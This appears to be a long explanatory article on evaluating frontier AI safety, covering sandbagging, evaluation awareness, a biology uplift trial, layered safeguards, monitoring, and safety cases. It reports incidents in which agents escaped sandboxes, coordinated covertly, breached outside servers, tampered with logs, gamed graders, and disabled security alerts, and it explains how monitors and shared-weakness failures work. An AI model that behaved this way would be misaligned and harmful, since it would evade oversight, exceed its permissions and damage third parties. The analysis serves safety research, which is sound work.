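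A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possible, whether a person instructs the model to do it or the model chooses to. More trials wouldn't help, since the model could underperform in all of them.

### Models that suspect a test

A model can hold back selectively only if it can tell when it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. On 2 December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology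 news site 凤凰网科技.

The figure measures how often the model's reasoning raised the question of whether it was being tested, not how often it concluded that it was or behaved differently as a result. It also comes from a single test. Judging whether Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use would require the equivalent figure for real use. If the model wonders about evaluation in 90% of ordinary tasks too, its suspicion is a poor way to tell them apart, but if it does so in only 1%, it can recognise tests almost perfectly.

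Anthropic's measure is more directly about behaviour. Its investigators use interpretability tools, which read some of a model's internal states, and another model scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached this level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the test results for it.

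OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what an evaluation was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One might expect the opposite, that models behave better when they suspect a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though failure rates differed between tests and real use.

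A model can also become more dangerous when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

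Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is aligned if a misaligned model would probably pass too. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and that a well-aligned model passes 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If a misaligned model would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.6%. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that developers should measure how well a model could evade detection before deciding how much to trust a clean result.

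### 153 novices in a biology laboratory

Experiments on people avoid some of these problems because they measure what a model enables its users to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous content.

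Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it, but AI may still have had an effect.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. With only nine successes, the trial had little power to detect an effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have failed to find a significant difference roughly 70% of the time.

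Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They planned this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

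| Measure | Estimate (with AI ÷ without) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core sequence | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Success on a typical task, combined analysis | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Given these intervals, a tenfold increase in novices' success looks very unlikely for the models and conditions in the trial. The result could reassure someone who would accept up to a threefold increase, but not someone who would accept at most a 20% increase. The paper's conclusion that AI did not "substantially" increase completion is more defensible than a claim that it added no risk.

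The trial also tested only novices who worked alone and used models from mid-2025, which often produced incorrect genetic sequences. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, and a small team with some training might use them more effectively. The trial did not measure how many people would attempt an attack.

The benefit was much clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, and the 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87 lies well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation. Together the two experiments suggest that novices in mid-2025 needed more than written answers, and that a lack of practical laboratory skill still held them back. A developer that used only the computer-based result would probably overestimate how much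 AI helped novices, while one that used only the laboratory trial could miss a real benefit.

### Margins, monitoring and harder tests

AI developers can build in a safety margin, as engineers do when they don't know the exact strength of a beam. They can apply safeguards before tests show that a model needs them, or make the safeguards stricter than the known risk requires. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because it was better at cybersecurity than its predecessor, and let its filters continue to block some harmless requests.

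A safety margin works if it is larger than the error it has to cover. If better tools might triple a model's success rate on a dangerous task, a developer could require safeguards once the model reaches a third of the success rate it considers dangerous. Engineers can break sample beams to measure how much their strength varies. AI developers have less evidence for sizing a margin, because the tools that will improve a model's performance may not exist yet. Wider margins also block more legitimate work, so developers have a commercial reason to keep them small.

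Monitoring after release covers far more trials than laboratory testing can. If people use a model a billion times and the developer finds no failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in a billion, provided that monitoring catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6 in a billion. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. Its monitoring has still found problems in real work. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them.

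Looking for rare failures in a released model exposes people to those failures. Releasing the model in stages limits how many occur. After n uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably at most 3/n, so a next stage of n uses should produce at most about three failures on average, and one of 10n uses at most about 30. That may be acceptable when a failure means a deleted file that someone can restore, but not when a single failure could start a pandemic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for keeping tests before release but relying more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

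When a failure is too serious to wait for, developers can make tests harder than real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what they can reach. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

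About 1,800 scenarios are enough to measure failures this common. The true rate for Mythos 5.2 in such conditions is probably between 2% and 4%, so its improvement over Mythos 5 is real. Anthropic measured 3.3% for another model, Opus 5.5, which is too close to Mythos 5.2's rate to show which of the two fails less often. If ordinary work tempts a model less than these scenarios do, its failure rate there should be lower. That inference doesn't hold if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test, and Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

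OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which repeatedly change a task to find conditions that make a model misbehave. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. This kind of search can reveal failures that random trials would almost never reach. It can't measure how often they would occur in practice, because the auditors look for the worst conditions rather than typical ones.

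Anthropic tries to make its tests harder for models to recognise by basing scenarios on real internal work, and it uses several arguments for safety instead of relying on tests alone. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if both depend on the model being unable to recognise a test, a mistake about that would undermine both, and the chance that both fail could be close to 1%.

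## Layered safeguards and the failures they share

When engineers can't make one safeguard reliable enough, they usually put others behind it, an approach they call defence in depth. If a burglar picks a bank's locks, the alarm or the guard can still stop him. In November 2026 OpenAI grouped its protections into four layers: alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing, safeguards that block an action, and monitoring.

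The arithmetic is attractive. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a miss by one layer makes a miss by the others no more likely. All three then miss the same action with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if 2% of the time a single cause defeats all three at once, the total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098

or about 2.1%. That is 21 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The best way to lower it is not the obvious one.

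| Change to the three layers | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.10% |
| Add a fourth layer, which the shared cause also defeats | 2.01% |
| Cut each layer's own miss rate from 10% to 1% | 2.00% |
| Halve the shared cause | 1.10% |
| Add a fourth layer, which the shared cause doesn't affect | 0.21% |

Safeguards that share a weakness can fail together, which reliability engineers call common-cause failure. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had several backup generators in case one failed, but a single tsunami in 2011 disabled nearly all of them. Engineers often measure this problem with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that its duplicates share. They estimate it from operating records, which are scarce for frontier AI.

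Testing the layers one at a time won't reveal the shared cause. In the example, each layer alone would miss 11.8% of dangerous actions, which is close to 10%. If we know only that each layer misses 10%, we can conclude only that all three together miss at most 10%. Getting to 0.1% requires assuming that the layers' misses are independent.

### Attackers that search, and overseers that resemble them

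Unlike a tsunami, an AI agent trying to finish a task may well look for a weakness that the safeguards share, and it can try many times. If it had to get past all three layers in a single attempt, and the layers failed independently, it would need 1,000 attempts on average. If it can work on one layer at a time and keep its progress, it needs about ten attempts per layer, or 30 altogether. These figures assume that nobody reacts to the failed attempts, so an alarm that stops the agent early may help more than another layer.

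Developers increasingly use one model to monitor another, which makes it harder to believe that safeguards fail independently. Two models that learned from similar data may miss the same trick. Monitors that read a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, can also fail together, because all of them are less likely to catch cheating if the model leaves its intention to cheat out of that reasoning.

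### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym in July 2026 to measure how well several models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Instead they used an internal service for installing software to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and they looked for answers elsewhere.

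The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host them. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They later gained full control of a research computing cluster at OpenAI. The company's customer data was not affected. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

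*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR. Greenblatt writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July. The agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs, which investigators depend on.

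All this effort gained the agents nothing. Most of them already had the hidden answer, but they had read the public description of the test and believed the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version didn't do. The hardest tasks caused most of the trouble. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Some agents refused to join in, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". So alignment training had some effect, but their refusals don't protect anyone if other agents carry on. Even if 99% of 1,200 agents had refused, the other 12 could still have shared what they found.

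### The assumptions behind the layers

OpenAI had called the test setting "a highly isolated environment", as TechCentral.ie reported in July. It had tested the sandboxes, but many of them used the same installation service with the same login details, and that service could reach the internet. A flaw in the service weakened every sandbox that depended on it.

Other layers were switched off. OpenAI deliberately runs such tests with reduced safeguards. It also had monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't using them on these evaluations. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model. A layer that isn't running misses everything, so it doesn't reduce the chance that all the layers fail.

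Human oversight failed too. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff said the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the installation service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

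The failure of one layer may also have damaged another. The research model was in training while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model, and that training reinforced it. The containment failure may therefore have helped to make the model more inclined to look for weaknesses.

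One mistaken belief could explain several of these failures. Someone who believes a model can't find new flaws in well-made software could see a shared service as a reasonable convenience, put off monitoring, and treat a strange message board as a curiosity. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. If that understanding underestimated the model, another layer based on it might also have failed. OpenAI now wants "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for each security objective.

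### What OpenAI changed in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then let work resume case by case. This was in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI also began to move risky work into stronger sandboxes and remove shared services. It designed the new network controls so that breaking into one part would not, by itself, give an agent internet access.

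Monitoring became compulsory whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the model that later reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, monitoring covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models.

The company set two targets. The system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep acting for an hour after detection even if both targets were met.

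OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides the system into four stages, and a Spanish-language news report, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, describes them in more detail. Lightweight detectors scan the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to a reviewing model. An investigating agent can then examine the whole history, and for sensitive work an automated check compares that history with network records.

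These stages save computing power, but a later stage mostly sees what an earlier one has passed on, so every stage has to catch a case before it reaches a person. Their miss rates therefore don't multiply like those of the three layers above. If three such stages each missed 10% of the cases they saw, the system would miss 27%. OpenAI reduces this problem by tuning the detectors to flag too much and by passing on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

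OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. OpenAI had also used what it learned from investigating the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the replay was probably an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be. In a replay of a different model's misbehaviour, OpenAI found that new safeguards caught considerably more than before and missed only actions that OpenAI judged to be low severity.

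An alert also has to lead somebody to stop the activity, which the one in June did not.

### The September lapse

On 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions again. Its task was to use a stored copy of the web to identify the author of a blog post. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent first asked a test question, was told that Paris is the capital of France, and then sent 18 more questions.

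In its safety case for the training, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI also abandoned that training run and added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access.

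The agent did this even though its training had already penalised the behaviour, and OpenAI says the penalty was correct. A penalty can make behaviour rarer without eliminating it, so there is good reason to have other layers, but this doesn't justify assuming that they will seldom be needed.

### From training to release

According to OpenAI's November account, the company relies on different safeguards at different stages. During research, it can't yet depend on a model's alignment, so it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the sandboxes so that staff can find gaps.

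Employees who use a model for practical work may give it access to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems. A sandbox that blocked all of these would make the model useless for that work, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring at this stage. Alignment and system-level controls become even more important as the model's access widens on release.

This is sensible, since a company learns more about a model as it trains and tests it. It also means containment weakens as the model gains access to more things it could damage. Alignment then has to provide some of the protection that containment no longer does. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't test a model's alignment exhaustively and has to rely on indirect measures.

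### Reductions and one bound

The changes differ in what they establish about risk. Most of the evidence supports a reduction, usually for one type of failure.

| Safeguard | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software | Models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold | A reduction in that test |
| Expanded monitoring | An alert in about 30 minutes in the July replay, and within 15 minutes in September | Faster detection of similar incidents |
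| Stronger network isolation | OpenAI's models attack it to find gaps, but one agent got through in September | A plausible reduction, but no bound |
| Two extra network blocks | Either would have stopped the September access | A reduction for that route |
| Central stop system | Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision | A bound on stopping time, not on harm |
| New alignment training | OpenAI has described the methods | Neither, without results |

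The 100-fold reduction is large, and according to Axios, OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the July incident. But if 120 of the 1,200 agents would attack infrastructure without these safeguards, about one would still do so with them, and it could share what it learned if the agents found a way to communicate.

The stop system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* comes closest to a bounded claim. It also halts the models' output if it fails, so a breakdown can't leave the models running unattended. But the 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, and in September the delay before anyone stopped the run was more than 200 times that long.

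Time limits help only if a model needs longer than the limit to cause serious harm. The July agents took more than 30 hours to go from escaping to breaching Hugging Face. Agents working 60 times as fast would need about half an hour, and the first alert might arrive as they got in.

### What a disclosed failure is evidence of

The case for learning from failures is strong. In July OpenAI took 11 days to detect the activity after the agents regained internet access, but in September it took 15 minutes. The investigation also found flaws in another company's software, which OpenAI reported so the company could fix them. If developers did not disclose such incidents, others would have to discover the same weaknesses independently.

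METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and systems, and California has sued the company.

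The same record undermines OpenAI's earlier confidence. The company thought its July test was highly isolated, although its own staff had already seen agents reach the internet. In August it described controls meant to prevent a single compromise from giving access to the internet, but in September a single gap was enough to give that access. Each fix is evidence that the old system was less secure than its operators believed, but little evidence of how many gaps remain. By the rule of three, even two months without a lapse would be compatible with an underlying rate as high as 1.5 lapses a month.

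OpenAI's safeguards are probably better than they were in June, even though its judgement in June was wrong. The company should be most worried that it made two similar mistakes about containment within three months. It gave no probability of an escape in its August accounts, so nobody can use the September lapse to check how far off its estimate was.

Learning from failures also requires that people survive them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

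Critics disagree about what OpenAI should have to show before it trains such models. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan's complaint that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead while it tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks training should go ahead only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for it and did, but not if the damage had no limit.

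Heelan asks for no harm and thezvi asks for a limit on it, but OpenAI's evidence mostly shows that the harm has been reduced. Hugging Face learned only on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably behind the break-in, so it never had a chance to accept or refuse the risk.

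## Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write one so that a regulator or a colleague can see how each test result or design decision supports the conclusion, and where the reasoning might fail.

A safety case makes a top-level claim about the whole system, specifying its use and setting. This claim is divided into sub-claims that would together make it true, each with its own evidence, such as test results or operating records. The safety case also lists the assumptions it relies on without proof and the doubts that could defeat the argument. A doubt can defeat a sub-claim even if the supporting evidence is accurate. For example, a correct test result may be irrelevant because the developer has since retrained the model.

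Whoever writes a safety case first has to decide what counts as the system. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world that the designer is responsible for. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some risks that nobody deals with, while one that is too wide makes the designer answer for risks that nobody on the project can control. In OpenAI's July tests, a boundary around each sandbox would have left out the shared installation service that the agents used to reach the internet.

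Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used format, claims are called "goals" and items of evidence are called "solutions". Special symbols mark unfinished parts of the argument.

### Reactors, oil platforms and aircraft

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Offshore oil followed after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Since regulations passed in 1992, companies have had to prepare a safety case for each offshore installation. About three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation by 2014. Carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings use safety cases too.

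Safety cases suit regulation in which the authority sets a goal and the company has to show how it will meet it. With detailed rules, an inspector can check each requirement, but the rules may not fit an unusual design. Frontier AI has few settled technical standards, which makes the goal-based approach attractive but also means that someone has to judge whether each safety case is good enough.

### A case for one model and one harm

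The numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to offer a model with advanced biology skills to registered research institutions for a year, through its own website and with a filter running. Its top claim is that under these conditions the model has less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of contributing decisively to a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. This threshold is the British limit for chemical sites, scaled to 1,000 deaths. The claim covers theft of the model's weights.

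| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users send at most 500 dangerous requests a year | Last year's records for an older model | The new model attracts the same kind of user | Criminals buy researchers' passwords |
| The filter blocks at least 99% of them | Tests by outside experts | Attackers' requests resemble the test requests | Someone finds a general way around the filter |
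| Each answered request has at most a one-in-a-million chance of leading to such an attack | Biologists' estimates for each step of an attack | Attackers still need laboratory skill | Another tool supplies that skill |
| The yearly chance of theft is at most 0.5%, and thieves would make at most 500 dangerous requests | A security audit and an assessment of likely thieves | Thieves keep their copy to themselves | Thieves publish the weights |

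The developer then adds up the two routes to an attack:

Website: 500 × 1% × 1/1,000,000 = 5 in a million

Theft: 0.5% × 500 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.5 in a million

The total is at most 7.5 in a million per year, or about 1 in 133,000, which is within the limit.

The calculation depends on five separate limits, because the last row of the table contains two. If the developer is 95% confident in each limit, and errors are independent, it should be only about 77% confident that all five hold. The top claim could still hold despite a small error in one limit, but not a large one. If there is a 1% chance that thieves would publish the weights, and people would then send the copies a million dangerous requests a year, this route alone adds about 32 in a million to the risk, more than three times the limit. The case then fails even though every test of the filter was accurate.

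### The step where someone accepts the risk

If the developer deals with that doubt and the figure of 7.5 in a million stands, the safety case should state that this risk remains and name the risk owner who accepts it. Under Britain's ALARP principle, the developer would also have to show that no further safeguard was reasonably practicable, even though the risk is below the limit.

Evidence and arithmetic support the claim that the risk is "below 1 in 100,000". Concluding that this is "acceptably safe" also requires a judgement that this level of risk is tolerable for everyone exposed, so a reader can accept every figure in the table and still reject the conclusion.

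AI developers often leave this step out. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that deliberative alignment could cut a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues regard this as an implicit argument that risk has been reduced, and suggest that the remaining scheming may be a residual risk the developer has accepted. A full safety case would make that acceptance explicit.

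### From "acceptably safe" to "safe"

If the developer changes its top claim to "this model is safe", most readers will take it to mean that the model can't contribute to an attack. The sub-claims would then have to establish that theft is impossible, and that either the filter blocks every dangerous request or no answer could ever help an attacker. But the developer's own figures allow for five dangerous requests a year to get past the filter. The word "safe" also leaves out the time limit and the setting, so people may apply it to next year's users or to a version without the filter.

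Engineers do not always distinguish "safe" from "acceptably safe". A 2007 British defence standard, the source of a widely used definition, describes a case that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", which specifies the setting but omits "acceptably". In AI, one published template includes the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for attaching evidence directly to this claim without an argument to connect them. Claiming that there is no risk is also a problem in itself. Their own example has a similar weakness. Its top goal is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", which, read literally, excludes the residual risk they discuss elsewhere in the paper.

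### Four kinds of argument for AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method for companies and regulators deciding whether to train or release advanced AI. They define a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability.** The model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
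- **Control.** The developer's measures would prevent a catastrophe even if an untrusted model tried to cause one.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference.** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

The inability argument is the easiest to support with tests, but developers can no longer use it once models become capable enough. By July 2026, several had lost it for biological misuse. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, partly because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Deference requires a convincing safety case for the advisers themselves.

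Later that year, Buhl and colleagues proposed that frontier developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal applies to companies that train frontier models, not those that build products on top of them. Companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves, or governments could require them. Buhl and colleagues also discussed what still had to happen before the method was ready.

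### Anthropic's sketch of a case for a deceptive model

Anthropic published three sketches that show how difficult a trustworthiness argument could become. They concern a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to deceive its testers. The developer has to rule out three kinds of sabotage: harming the organisation that uses the model, hiding abilities or motives until release, and undermining the systems that oversee the model.

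One sketch relies on interpretability tools. The developer breaks the model's internal activity into "features", each roughly matching a concept, and identifies those linked to deception or harmful plans. Software monitors these features while people use the model, and ends the session if one of the most worrying features becomes active. If this happens more than a few times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

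The developer also checks whether the model is underperforming on purpose. It tells the model either that it is being tested or that nobody is watching. It also adjusts internal features related to truth so that the model treats the statement as true. If the model does much better when told that nobody is watching, it was probably underperforming on purpose in tests.

The developer tests the method on three models that it has deliberately made dangerous. The worrying features must become active every time one of these models misbehaves. The developer never uses the features in training, because that could teach a model to hide them. The main weakness is that real misalignment might look different inside a model than it does in the three chosen for the test, so the detectors could pass and still miss it.

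All of the evidence in the sketch is imaginary, and the sketch assumes that the experiments turn out well. Anthropic wanted a safety case to end, ideally, in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but the sketches include no probabilities and no limit to compare them with. The author concluded that none of the three fully dealt with sabotage. A full case would need far more detail and could run to hundreds of pages.

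### Whether AI researchers misread the older practice

Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both justify using safety cases for AI partly on the grounds that other industries use them. Feakins et al., who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that this justification fails if AI researchers borrow the name without the methods.

In established practice, engineers start the safety case when development starts and update it until they retire the system. Much of the AI literature instead treats it as an argument for release, written once the model exists. Feakins and colleagues object mainly to this timing, and they use aircraft engines as a comparison. An engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the evidence. An AI developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong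 has much less evidence that the model is safe.

They also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as one for the first phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They disagree with a suggestion from AISI researchers that arguments about a company's culture matter mainly for weaker systems, because they think a more capable and less transparent model is more likely to need a careful organisation around it.

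The comparison with engines is limited because a model's behaviour emerges from training, whereas engineers can calculate how a fan blade will bend from the shape and material they choose. A record of careful decisions about data and training method is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of engineering's quantitative methods may not work well for frontier AI, and that the field lacks the standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. Still, the July incident supports their point about timing, because the agents did the damage during an internal evaluation.

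### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, eight days after an agent in training had again got past the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

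A safety case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the measures. Staff and AI agents would check the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating. Developers would set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and work could not go ahead if a model exceeded them. They would also store records of agents' activity in a form nobody can alter. If staff didn't acknowledge a priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

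Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, another team member must look for flaws in the safety case, assess the risk independently and write a dissent report, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. Staff must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case.

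The leaders who approve a run are in effect its risk owners. OpenAI's list also has an item called "residual risk completeness", which suggests that a safety case should account for every risk that remains. A complete list would help the leaders see what they are accepting, but they would still have to decide how much risk is too much. thezvi would extend veto power to the board and technical staff, so that it doesn't rest with a single level of management.

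OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star". It reasons that AI models gain new and complex behaviour at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. AI developers lack the kind of experience that engineers use to argue that a new aircraft is safe, which includes decades of work with similar wings and engines. A safety case for a training run is even harder to make, because the model changes during the run and the argument has to cover what it might become.

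The guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, but they cover only reinforcement learning and leave the use of the finished model to OpenAI's other safety reviews. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes and said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### Looking for evidence of safety

In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency of people to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will probably find reasons to think so. Leveson wanted them to look for ways the system could cause harm. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has also argued that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

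Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case records that kind of work, because engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development. This answers the criticism only if someone has a strong reason to find problems. For its dissent report, OpenAI gives one person the task of finding them, but that person still works for the company and may have less time than the team that wrote the case.

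Outside assessors have more independence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

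These claims are well suited to a sceptical search because they are specific enough to be refuted. A single attempt at subversion during internal use would refute the third, whereas "our models are well aligned" is so vague that almost no evidence could refute it.

### The Nimrod

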